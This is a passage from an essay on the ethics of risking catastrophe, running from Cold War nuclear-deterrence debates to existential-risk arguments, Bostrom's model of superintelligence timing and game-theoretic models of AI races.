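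Some critics reject the exception altogether. Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, argues that leaders always have a morally better alternative to attacking civilians, and often a strategically better one. *A Critical Analysis of Michael Walzer's Just War Theory* (1980) finds the theory incoherent, because Walzer forbids overriding a person's rights merely for the greater good but permits it for the sake of a political community. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, replies that Walzer limits the exception tightly, and that it fits the special value he places on political communities.

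An exception for a "supreme emergency" probably could not cover a risk to everyone else. Churchill used the phrase in December 1939, when he wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway to cut off Germany's iron ore. Britain was not then close to defeat, so the plan would have failed Walzer's conditions. Even a real emergency would not obviously permit a risk of extinction, because extinction would destroy every political community, including the one in danger. The United Nations had 149 member states in 1977. If each counted equally, a 1% risk of destroying them all would be an expected loss of about one and a half countries, more than the single country that the risk might save.

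### Expected harm and the disaster avoidance rule

The American philosopher Douglas Lackey argued against deterrence in 1982 by comparing expected harms. As Lackey (1985) recounts in *Immoral Risks*, he estimated that a two-sided nuclear war under deterrence would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided Soviet attack on a disarmed United States. If lives matter most, deterrence is better only if it cuts the chance of nuclear war by a factor of more than fifteen. For example, if a disarmed United States faced a 15% chance of attack, deterrence would have to keep the chance of war below 1%. Lackey did not believe that deterrence reduced the risk that much.

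This comparison leaves out Soviet domination, which Lackey treated as a secondary matter. It also depends on a ratio of probabilities that nobody could measure. The philosopher Gregory Kavka, who later published a reply to Lackey, had tried in 1980 to do without such numbers. He saw a choice between a smaller risk of the greater disaster, nuclear war, and a larger risk of the lesser disaster, Soviet domination. Calculating expected harm was not much use without reliable figures. Kavka also rejected maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Because maximin ignores probabilities, it could favour disarmament even if the chance of war under deterrence were one in a billion.

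Kavka's own rule applies under what he called two-dimensional uncertainty, where the chooser can confidently rank the outcomes by badness and by likelihood but has no reliable numbers for either. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, quotes the rule: "it is rational to select the alternative that minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence." Kavka believed that war was less likely under deterrence than Soviet domination would be after disarmament. He therefore concluded that deterrence was permissible, even though it carried the greater risk of war, the worse disaster.

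Minimising the probability of disaster is a poor rule when one disaster is far larger than the other. Suppose a government must choose between a 1% chance that everyone dies and a 2% chance that one million people die. The rule favours the 1% chance. With the 1985 population of about 4.9 billion, the expected death toll is 49 million for that choice and 20,000 for the alternative.

Kavka could answer that his rule does not apply here, because the example gives the numbers. But a government rarely knows only which disaster is larger and which is more likely. It might know that one is thousands of times larger than the other and at most ten times less likely. These rough limits are enough to choose between the options, and following the rule would mean ignoring them.

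Leaving aside other outcomes, let p be the chance of extinction under deterrence and q the chance of Soviet domination after disarmament. On the scale used earlier, the expected losses are p and q(1 − v), so deterrence is better only if q is more than 1/(1 − v) times p. If v is 0.2, domination must be more than 1.25 times as likely as extinction for deterrence to be better, and Kavka's rule is nearly right. If v is 0.984, as in the example of a Communist regime that lasts 200 years, domination must be more than 62 times as likely. Kavka's position was stronger for a nuclear war that most of humanity would survive, since the two disasters would then be closer in size.

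McMahan also pointed out that Kavka compared only the chance of war under deterrence with the chance of domination after disarmament, although each policy could lead to either disaster. Suppose deterrence carries a 5% chance of war and a 4% chance of domination, while disarmament carries a 1% chance of war and a 7% chance of domination. War under deterrence is less likely than domination after disarmament, as Kavka assumed. Yet the total chance of disaster is 9% under deterrence and 8% under disarmament, so his own rule favours disarmament. McMahan did not claim to know the real numbers, but he noted that supporters of deterrence themselves often warned that small American weaknesses could let the Soviet Union force a surrender.

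Kavka and Lackey also disagreed about whether it is wrong to threaten retaliation. Lackey argued that an intention can be wrong even if it is never acted on, as when a man intends to spit in the face of any member of a certain minority he meets but is unlikely ever to meet one. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka replied that this man's intention prevents nothing, whereas a deterrent threat may be the only way to prevent a grave injustice. It could therefore be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Lackey maintained that such a terrible threat is justified only if we are nearly certain it will work. Kavka answered that the acceptable risk also depends on how bad the deterred act would be, which again requires comparing war with domination.

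### What extinction adds to the deaths

Both men's comparisons left open how much worse it would be if nobody survived. The American journalist Jonathan Schell argued in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) that extinction differs in kind from mass death. Survivors of a war that killed billions could mourn the dead and continue what they had begun, but extinction would also prevent all later generations from being born and leave nobody to whom the loss could matter. Schell accepted that scientists could not be sure a nuclear war would end humanity, but he thought the possibility was reason enough not to risk one, because there would be no second chance.

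This conclusion is hard to apply if every policy carries some risk of extinction. Disarmament might also lead to war, for instance if the United States later rearmed in a crisis. A government would still have to compare the probabilities, however grave the loss.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit made Schell's point more exact in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

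Parfit's view depends on the possibility that survivors of the 99% war would rebuild. Deaths alone would not support it, because with 4.9 billion people alive, the 99% war kills about 4.85 billion and the 100% war only 49 million more. Parfit noted that civilisation was only a few thousand years old and that the Earth could remain habitable for at least a billion more. A population of one billion that lasted even a million years, with lives of 70 years, would include about 14 trillion people. Nick Bostrom later made much larger estimates. Parfit also thought that extinction would end the arts, the sciences and moral progress when they might still be near their beginning, so his view does not depend only on the number of happy lives.

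The comparison assumes that the survivors recover. If they would probably die out within a century, the 99% war is almost as bad as the 100% war. The comparison also ranks outcomes without establishing what anyone may do to prevent the worst one. Finally, it relies on the disputed premise that people who might never exist can give us reasons to act.

### People who might never exist

McMahan defended that premise as part of a case for American nuclear disarmament. He argued that nuclear war would be a much greater evil than Soviet domination, and that disarmament would not raise the chance of domination by significantly more than it reduced the chance of war. He concluded that disarmament was better than the existing policy, but left open whether a small arsenal, just large enough to deter an attack, would be better still.

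The most distinctive part of McMahan's case is about future generations. He began with a child whose life would be so miserable that it would be worse than not existing. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create such a child, and he thought the best explanation was that doing so would harm the child. But if someone can be harmed by coming into existence, someone else can benefit from it. Since we have some moral reason to benefit people, he concluded that we have some reason to create people whose lives would be worth living, and a strong reason not to prevent the enormous number of such lives that might follow ours.

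Many philosophers reject this conclusion. On a person-affecting view, an act can be wrong only if there is, or will be, someone for whom it is bad or worse. Parents who create a miserable child have therefore wronged someone, but preventing future people from existing wrongs none of them. The philosopher Jan Narveson similarly said that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. On this view, extinction would still be harmful because it would kill everyone alive, but it would not involve the further loss that Parfit thought was so much greater.

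McMahan replied that the person-affecting view also weakens the case against Soviet rule. Soviet rule would change whom people married and when they had children. After a few generations, everyone alive would be someone who would not have been born without it, so it would not have made them worse off if their lives were worth living.

He also offered a counterexample to the person-affecting view. Suppose a policy gives people alive now a small benefit but permanently lowers the quality of life in the distant future, while also changing who is born. No future person is worse off than he or she would have been, yet the policy seems plainly wrong. This is a good reason to doubt the person-affecting view, but it does not show that we have a reason to create people, because the future is full of people whether or not the policy is adopted. Someone could hold that whoever lives later should live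 well, and still see no loss to future people if nobody lives later at all.

If the person-affecting view is right, a tyranny that lasted 10,000 years would be bad mainly for people alive when it began, as long as later lives were still worth living. Hook's fear that Communist rule might never end and Russell's hope that humanity could outlast it would both lose much of their force. The relevant period would be the next few decades, and v could be as low as the 0.2 in the earlier example of someone who looks only 50 years ahead. A state that ignores merely possible people ignores most of what extinction would destroy, so it may have more reason to risk extinction to avoid defeat.

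Even if possible people count, McMahan did not show how much. If the benefit of living were all that mattered, failing to settle a second planet could be as bad as extinction, since each might deny life to the same number of people. McMahan found this hard to believe, and explained that extinction is worse because it would also end human culture and take away much of the meaning of living people's projects.

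McMahan also had to avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If every additional worthwhile life makes the world better, a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members flourish. McMahan treated the quality and the number of lives as separate values, and denied that numbers can always make up for lost quality. This is reasonable, but it lets a critic agree that possible people matter and still give them little weight. His case against deterrence is more secure where it relies on the billions of living people whom a nuclear war would kill.

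### Neutral countries and imposed risk

Many of those people lived in countries with no part in the Cold War. Dworkin, in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), points out that even someone who blamed every citizen of an aggressor state for its attack could not also blame foreigners killed by fallout. The same is true of victims of a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the planet. McMahan doubted that most people in uninvolved countries gained much from deterrence, because he thought that for many people outside Europe and North America, life in a world dominated by the Soviet Union might be no worse than the life they had.

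Dworkin argued that a country that threatens nuclear retaliation must be able to show the people it endangers that they benefit from the policy overall. Kavka thought this was too demanding, because we accept quarantines that may not benefit the people they confine and car traffic that may not benefit everyone who does not drive. He also held that a man who can save himself from exploding dynamite only by throwing it out of a window may do so even if it could injure people outside. In his view, a large enough benefit to some groups can justify a loss to others.

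These examples support a weaker conclusion than the one Kavka needed. A government usually quarantines people who live under its laws and may need the same protection in the next epidemic. Someone in Kenya or Brazil had no such connection to American or Soviet nuclear policy. And few people would let the man throw his dynamite if it might destroy the whole town.

Lackey made a similar point with an idea from the legal scholar George Fletcher, who argued that imposing risks is fair when they are reciprocal. Drivers, for example, endanger each other. By Lackey's count, the five countries that practised deterrence in the mid-1980s had 33% of the world's people. The other two thirds could not impose a similar risk in return, and the nuclear powers were working to prevent them from ever doing so.

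Lackey also compared deterrence with driving in the United States, where drivers killed about 20,000 people a year. If a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States, that would equal 10,000 years of driving deaths. Deterrence would therefore kill fewer people a year on average than driving only if the chance of it leading to such a disaster was below 0.01% a year. Lackey did not think anyone could honestly believe it was that safe.

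An absolute right not to be put at risk without consent would forbid too much, including flying an aircraft over another country. But a right can still limit risk to well below the level at which expected harms equal expected benefits. The people of neutral countries might also gain from deterrence if it prevented a world tyranny or a large conventional war. That benefit was uncertain, and the governments imposing the risk had a strong incentive to assume it existed.

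### Nye's defence of accepting some risk

Joseph Nye, a political scientist who had worked on nuclear policy in the Carter administration, rejected the idea that survival should take priority over every other value. In *Nuclear Ethics* (1986), as quoted by Kirkus Reviews, he warned that if we make life an absolute value "we are likely to get that value and little else." People routinely accept some danger for the sake of freedom, and he saw no reason a democracy could not do the same.

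A person who risks death for freedom still expects others to survive and enjoy that freedom. McMahan pointed out that people's willingness to risk their own lives does not imply that they are willing to risk everyone's. Nye's argument shows that some risk of extinction may be acceptable, but leaves open how much, and who may accept it on behalf of others.

He held that we have a duty to give future generations roughly equal access to important values, including equal chances of survival, according to Rohlfing (2023) in *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence*. Diplomatic Courier's *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?* adds that this duty does not require eliminating all risk, and that we cannot know how much risk people in the distant future would accept.

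Nye's duty to give later generations equal chances protects distant generations only if the risk keeps falling. Equal chances could mean only that each generation passes on the odds it received, but even a small constant risk adds up over many generations, just as a yearly risk of nuclear war adds up over decades.

Nye's maxims included minimising harm to innocent people, reducing the near-term risk of nuclear war and relying less on nuclear weapons over time. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Nye (2023) still held that some risk was unavoidable and that the moral task was to lower it. He had also accused Schell and others of the gambler's fallacy, because many arms races since 1850 had not ended in war. That charge fails against anyone who assumes a constant annual risk, and Nye's better reply was that the risk need not stay constant.

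### What the arguments imply about rivalry

Walzer's conditions require that defeat be imminent, so they don't permit a state to endanger others merely because it is behind a rival or might be overtaken. If they did cover such distant threats, both rivals could claim the exception, each citing the other's preparations as its emergency. *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* considers whether an enemy may also invoke supreme emergency. Bass, in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, examines the use of the idea to justify acquiring nuclear weapons, and finds most of the usual justifications for proliferation badly flawed.

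Lackey's and Kavka's comparisons require a government to estimate the chance of war, but that chance depends partly on the competition between the rivals. McMahan observed that each superpower felt it had to continue its research in case the other made a discovery that gave it a decisive advantage. Early work on missile defence led to missiles that carried several separately aimed warheads, which increased fears of a surprise attack. A step that looks safer on its own may therefore become more dangerous once the rival responds. McMahan also noted that his argument for disarmament applied equally to the Soviet Union and the United States. If both had accepted it, neither would have risked domination by a nuclear-armed rival.

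Parfit's comparison gives both sides a reason to reduce the risk of extinction, whichever of them would cause it. The same concern for later generations is also a reason to resist a tyranny that would never end, so the comparison does not always favour yielding. On the person-affecting view, both sides have much less reason to consider the distant future, and the decision depends more on what defeat would do to people alive now.

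The claims of neutral countries do not depend on which rival is better. The fact that Soviet policy endangered Brazilians would not make it fair to them for American policy to add to the risk of nuclear war. Nye's position allows a state to keep competing but requires it to look for ways to make the competition safer, such as arms control and reliable communication with its rival in a crisis.

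## 2002 to 2025: existential risk, the value of keeping options open, and the critics

Parfit judged extinction far worse than a war with survivors, but he did not turn that judgment into a rule for choosing policies. In 2002 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "existential risk" for extinction and anything else that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, which included both the nuclear war Russell feared and the permanent tyranny Hook feared. He proposed the rule that policies should keep the combined probability of these outcomes as low as possible.

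### Why safety outweighs speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an argument that seems to favour haste. Stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to support people with good lives, so the longer humanity delays settling other star systems, the more of those lives it loses.

To estimate the loss, Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If each person lived about a century, each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives.

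Bostrom's larger estimate is for minds simulated on computers instead of biological humans. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds. The loss is then about 10²⁹ lives per second. Philosophers disagree about whether a simulated mind would experience anything, but the argument also holds with the smaller estimate.

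Bostrom concluded that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should care far more about safety than about developing technology quickly. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years and every year of it would be equally valuable. A ten-year delay would lose one part in 100 million of that future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of ten million years. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom put the figure at more than ten million.

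In the worked case at the start, racing carried a 15% chance of catastrophe and restraint 5%. By Bostrom's reasoning, restraint would be better even if it delayed the settlement of space by about 100 million years, as long as it made no difference which state led. But if war and disease carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, waiting ten years would add about one percentage point of risk, and slower AI development would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than that to be worthwhile. By this argument, the best pace is the one that gives the highest total chance of survival, which is not always the slowest.

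The argument doesn't depend on leaving Earth either. In 2013 Bostrom calculated that if Earth supported a billion people at a time for another billion years, there would be 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average.

These results rest on contestable ethical views. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead argues that they depend largely on whether it is important that people exist in the future, whether each additional period of flourishing adds no less value than the one before, whether we should give future benefits the same weight as present ones, and whether we should maximise expected value even when the chance of making a difference is tiny and the stakes are enormous. He accepts all four claims. Someone who holds the person-affecting view would reject the first,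 and most of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives would then not count.

### Maxipok and the long reflection

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, "maxipok", for people who want to do good impartially. Under this rule, they should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He did not offer it as a complete morality.

In 2013 he also argued that, because people may be badly mistaken about what is ultimately valuable, they should be reluctant to commit humanity to any particular ideal. They should instead preserve, and if possible improve, humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and act on it. A permanent world constitution written in 1700, for example, would probably have protected slavery, even if the people who wrote it were sincere. This argument applies option value to the whole future, and it gives people a reason to prevent extinction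 even if they have no settled view of what humanity should do.

Toby Ord developed the idea in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six, with AI the largest single source of risk. He argued that humanity should first reach "existential security", where the risk is low and stays low. It could then undertake a "long reflection", a period in which people work out what kind of future would be best before they do anything irreversible. Even if this took centuries, it would take up only a tiny part of a future that might last for millions of years. Ord thought ordinary life and most kinds of progress could continue during this period.

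By this reasoning, competing states' military rank, national income and prestige don't matter in themselves. A lead over a rival matters only if it changes humanity's long-run prospects. A government can no longer assume its own victory counts as 1, since that victory could also end in a permanent tyranny. If a future led by one's own side has a 95% chance of being OK, and the other numbers from the worked case stay the same, racing is better only if a future led by the rival has less than about a 64% chance. To justify racing, a government would have to show that the rival's victory was much more likely than its own to ruin the future permanently, which is harder than showing that life under the rival would be worse.

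### When later generations cannot use the option

The option-value argument assumes that people will act well on what they learn. Suppose humanity must eventually choose between two futures, one worth 1 and the other worth 0.2, and nobody yet knows which is which. Committing now gives an average of 0.6. If people wait, learn the answer and always choose the better future, they get 1, so keeping the choice open is worth 0.4. But if they choose correctly only half the time, waiting gains nothing. If the people in power chose the worse future three times out of four, the average would fall to 0.4, which is worse than committing now.

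*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026), written at the research institute Forethought, gives reasons to expect some failures of this kind. A dictator might discover what is good and not care, or refuse to listen to moral arguments for fear they would change his mind. Some selfish desires, such as the desire to be richer than everyone else, have no natural limit when many people share them, which weakens the hope that people who become extremely rich will run out of selfish uses for their wealth and spend the rest on moral aims. Moral aims can also be mistaken, and a civilisation might devote its resources to building endless temples to a favoured god.

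A long reflection would also require cooperation. If one powerful group began to claim resources or fix its institutions permanently, the others might feel they had to do the same. The American economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that a body strong enough to prevent this for centuries might itself become a permanent world government. A similar difficulty defeated the plans for international control of the atomic bomb, and a long reflection would require restraint for much longer.

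Milder measures might preserve part of the benefit. MacAskill and Assadi suggest treaties that lapse unless governments renew them, and a temporary ban on acquiring resources in space. These rules would not require humanity to settle every question together, but they would still have to bind the states most able to ignore them.

Survival also keeps open futures that are worse than extinction. MacAskill and Assadi imagine one in which the solar system's resources all go to supporting huge numbers of beings in extreme and lasting pain. Making that future ten times as large would seem to make it about ten times as bad, yet many people feel that making a wonderful society ten times as large would make it far less than ten times as good. If value has a fairly low upper limit but no lower limit, even a tiny chance of suffering across many star systems could outweigh all the good that survival makes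 possible. MacAskill and Assadi raise this as a difficulty for people who defend maxipok by putting an upper limit on value, and they do not recommend extinction.

Unlike extinction, a terrible future could be ended by survivors, but only if the victims, or people who care about them, have the power to end it. An all-powerful regime could keep its own options open while leaving everyone else with none, so the option value of survival depends heavily on how widely people share power.

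### Futures between success and ruin

Maxipok divides outcomes into OK and catastrophic. MacAskill and Assadi argue that many important choices involve outcomes between the two. In their main example, terrorists could soon use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but would also make society more authoritarian and less diverse, permanently lowering the value of the future by 5%. Following maxipok would mean choosing the world government, even though the expected value of the future would be higher without it.

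MacAskill and Assadi split the value of an action into two parts:

Change in value = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

Here P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript 0 stands for doing nothing and 1 for taking the action. In the example, P rises from 0.99 to 1 and K falls from 1 to 0.95. The first part is a gain of 0.01 and the second a loss of 0.05, so the world government makes the future worse by 0.04.

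If K hardly varied, the second part would not matter. Bostrom has suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation might gradually approach the best possible one, which would be a reason to think K varies little. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this because future societies could hold different values for ever, and groups that pursued what is good might control only some of the world's resources. The total value could then be anywhere between almost none and almost the best possible.

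A defender of maxipok could also argue that the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade, as those of most past empires have. MacAskill and Assadi reply that AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because digital systems can make exact copies of themselves and check that their goals have not changed. They think lock-in of some kind is at least as likely this century as extinction. They would therefore give priority to any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, whether or not it involves a catastrophe.

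One reader of *Against Maxipok*, an online post that makes the same criticism, objected that the rule it attacks may be stricter than anything Bostrom held, and that the post did not show that working on the alternatives would do more good. Both points are reasonable, since a rule of thumb can be useful despite some exceptions, and lowering the risk of extinction may be easier than predicting which institutions will still matter in a million years.

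An awkward consequence of the criticism is that modest differences between countries can justify some risk of extinction, provided the differences would last for ever. Suppose a future led by the rival would be permanently 5% worse, and racing raises a state's chance of leading from 50% to 80%. If restraint carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, racing is justified as long as it adds less than about 1.4 percentage points to that risk. This is far below the ten points in the worked case, but under maxipok the acceptable addition would be zero, because both futures are OK. For AI, MacAskill and Assadi instead suggest distributing power so that no single country or company is predominant.

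### If the danger never passes

Bostrom's figure of ten million years also depends on humanity continuing to survive once it gets through the present danger. The philosopher David Thorstad challenged this assumption in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). In his simplest model, every century has the same value and carries the same risk of catastrophe, r. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected future is worth (1 − r)/r centuries. Applying Ord's figure of one in six to every century gives a value of five centuries.

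Removing all the risk from this century, and none from later ones, adds exactly one century to that total, whatever the value of r. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk adds f centuries. If r is one in six, one percentage point is 6% of the risk, so removing it adds six years. Bostrom estimated that the same reduction was worth more than ten million years.

A high continuing risk makes each success less valuable, because a later disaster will probably undo it. People who call for action often stress how dangerous the coming centuries will be, but in this model that pessimism weakens their case for astronomical benefits. Even if value grew over time, with the second century worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much and so on, the percentage point would be worth only 36 years at the present level.

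The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils" that will end. If the risk fell to one in 10,000 per century after this century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would add about 10,000 years to humanity's expected future. Thorstad accepts that a steep and lasting fall in risk would restore much of the value of acting now, but he finds little reason to expect one. Ord's case therefore depends on existential security being achievable as well as desirable.

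If rivals keep developing new weapons and each must match the other, getting through one round safely gives little lasting protection. In Thorstad's model, if the risk of existential catastrophe is one in six per century, halving it for this century alone adds half a century's worth of value, while halving it in every century adds six centuries' worth. An agreement that permanently halved the risk could therefore be worth twelve times as much as a policy that halved it only for this century. For the same reason, some people hope that a safe superintelligence would bring other risks under control.

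### Sacrifice and the case from living people

The American writer Jim Holt, reviewing *The Precipice* in 2021, objected that if lives in the distant future count as much as our own, and there could be an almost unlimited number of them, the present generation seems to owe them almost unlimited sacrifices. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves ten million lives on average. A government that reasoned this way could let a million living citizens die to achieve that reduction.

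Discounting the future would block this conclusion, but it is hard to see why the date alone should make a death matter less. At a rate of 1% a year, a death in a thousand years counts for about 1/21,000 of a death today, so a ruler in the eleventh century could have preferred 20,000 deaths today to one in their own time. A better answer may be that duties to help have limits. Parents have strong duties to their children, but nobody thinks they must give up everything for a slight improvement in their children's prospects. Similar limits would apply to what a government may demand of its citizens, even if extinction would be an immense loss.

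Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, accept that acting on the argument from future generations is too much to expect of a democracy. They then show that governments have good reason to do far more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use when deciding, for example, whether to make a road safer. It puts a price on small reductions in people's risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

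Shulman and Thornley estimate the danger by combining three of Ord's figures for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. If that risk is constant over the century, it is about 1.85% per decade. They count only catastrophes that kill at least five billion people out of a population of up to nine billion. After allowing for deaths from other causes, they put the average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

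A rough calculation shows why the method supports so much spending. Suppose precautions reduced the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade, and each of 340 million Americans had a five-in-nine chance of dying if it occurred. The precautions would then prevent about 190,000 American deaths on average. At $10 million per death prevented, they would be worth $1.9 trillion. Shulman and Thornley conclude that many available measures justify their cost by this method, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and stronger laboratory safety. They also conclude that a government following it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one guided by concern for the distant future.

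The inputs are uncertain. Ord's figures are judgements, and Shulman and Thornley call the estimates for AI the most speculative. They also assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill five billion people, which is near the high end of research estimates. But the conclusion can hold despite large errors. If the precautions achieved only a tenth of the assumed reduction, they would still be worth $190 billion.

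The same method gives a national government a selfish reason for caution in an AI race. Each additional percentage point of risk that everyone dies means 3.4 million American deaths on average. At $10 million each, that is $34 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. The $10 million figure comes from choices about much smaller risks, so the total is only a rough guide. A government that counted only its own citizens would still ignore about 96% of the people it endangered, so the method does not resolve neutral countries' complaint.

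Shulman and Thornley leave a smaller role for concern about the distant future. Some measures, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, do little for people alive now but could matter greatly later. They propose that governments fund these as far as citizens are willing to pay.

### The cost of waiting for people now alive

Any full account of living people's interests must also include the deaths that advanced AI might prevent. Bostrom noted in 2003 that the person-affecting view gives speed more weight. If nobody now alive would see the benefits of settling space, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a disaster comparable in scale to poverty and disease. But if new technology could help people now alive survive long enough to benefit, they would have an interest in getting it soon.

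Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that a superintelligence could lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Average remaining life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 1,400.

If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, and launching has a probability x of killing everyone, then launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If the superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be about 33%. The 97% limit depends almost entirely on an enormous extension of life that nobody has shown to be possible.

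A choice about when to launch is more realistic. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but some people die in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best waiting times for maximising life expectancy when future years count as much as present ones:

| Yearly fall in the risk from AI | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
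|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Each yearly fall is a percentage of the current risk, so a 10% fall takes an initial risk of 20% down to 18%. The longest waits in the table occur at intermediate rates of progress, because slow progress makes waiting less useful and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary.

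In the case where the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, a year of safety work would raise the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. Bostrom assumes that each person has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch. The gain and the loss almost cancel, so the best wait is only a few months.

But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. The constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan but exaggerates how many people would die in the next few years, because most deaths among people now alive will come decades later. With a rate of 1%, which allows for some ageing, the same calculation gives a wait of nearly nine years instead of eight months. The delays in the table are short partly because of this simplification.

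For humanity as a whole, the relevant risk of waiting is that some other disaster ends humanity first. If the chance of that were 0.1% a year, the best wait in the same case would be about 29 years. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* weighs such disasters against the risk of deployment, and suggests that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. It also finds that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more. Much of the disagreement between the two standpoints is about whether the loss to avoid while waiting is an individual's death or the end of humanity.

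Several changes to Bostrom's model favor a longer wait. If people discount future years at 3%, the wait in the case above rises from eight months to 2.6 years. Waiting also looks better if people value additional years less as life gets longer. Most people seem to, since they would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. The case for speed becomes stronger again if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer.

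Bostrom also considers a pause after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest at that point, because researchers could study the actual system and use it in their work. In many versions of the model, the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years. The people in charge could shorten the pause if test results were good and lengthen it if they were bad, provided they were willing to act on the results.

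In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does not present the paper as his complete view. He leaves out the interests of future generations and warns that a final judgement would have to consider other factors. Even within these limits, the comparison with surgery has a serious weakness, because whoever launches a superintelligence accepts the risk for everyone and not just for himself, as a patient does.

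Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than young and healthy people, who can more easily wait. He argues that giving priority to the worst off would therefore favour greater speed. But a young person with 60 good years ahead could lose all of them in a failed launch, and an average over the whole population does not show that imposing this risk would be fair.

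Bostrom also sets aside how the gains would be divided between countries, although the citizens of the leading country might benefit most. A state that has just built AGI could find it hard to pause if its rival was only a few months behind.

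## 2013 to 2026: what models of an AI race say about rational states

A state that wants to pause has to consider what its rival will do, and the rival faces the same problem. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Rational players can end up in an equilibrium that is bad for all of them. Since 2013, researchers have built models of AI races to find out when that would happen.

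### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

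The maximum µ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 1, the largest possible difference in skill is worth as much as abandoning every precaution. If µ is much larger, a team gains little by skipping precautions.

In the model, a team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. The formula for racing and restraint uses the same scale, so its v equals 1 − e. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe success.

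In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If one of n teams gives up a small amount of safety, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because it matters who wins only if the AI is safe. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain equals the loss when:

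s = µ/(en)

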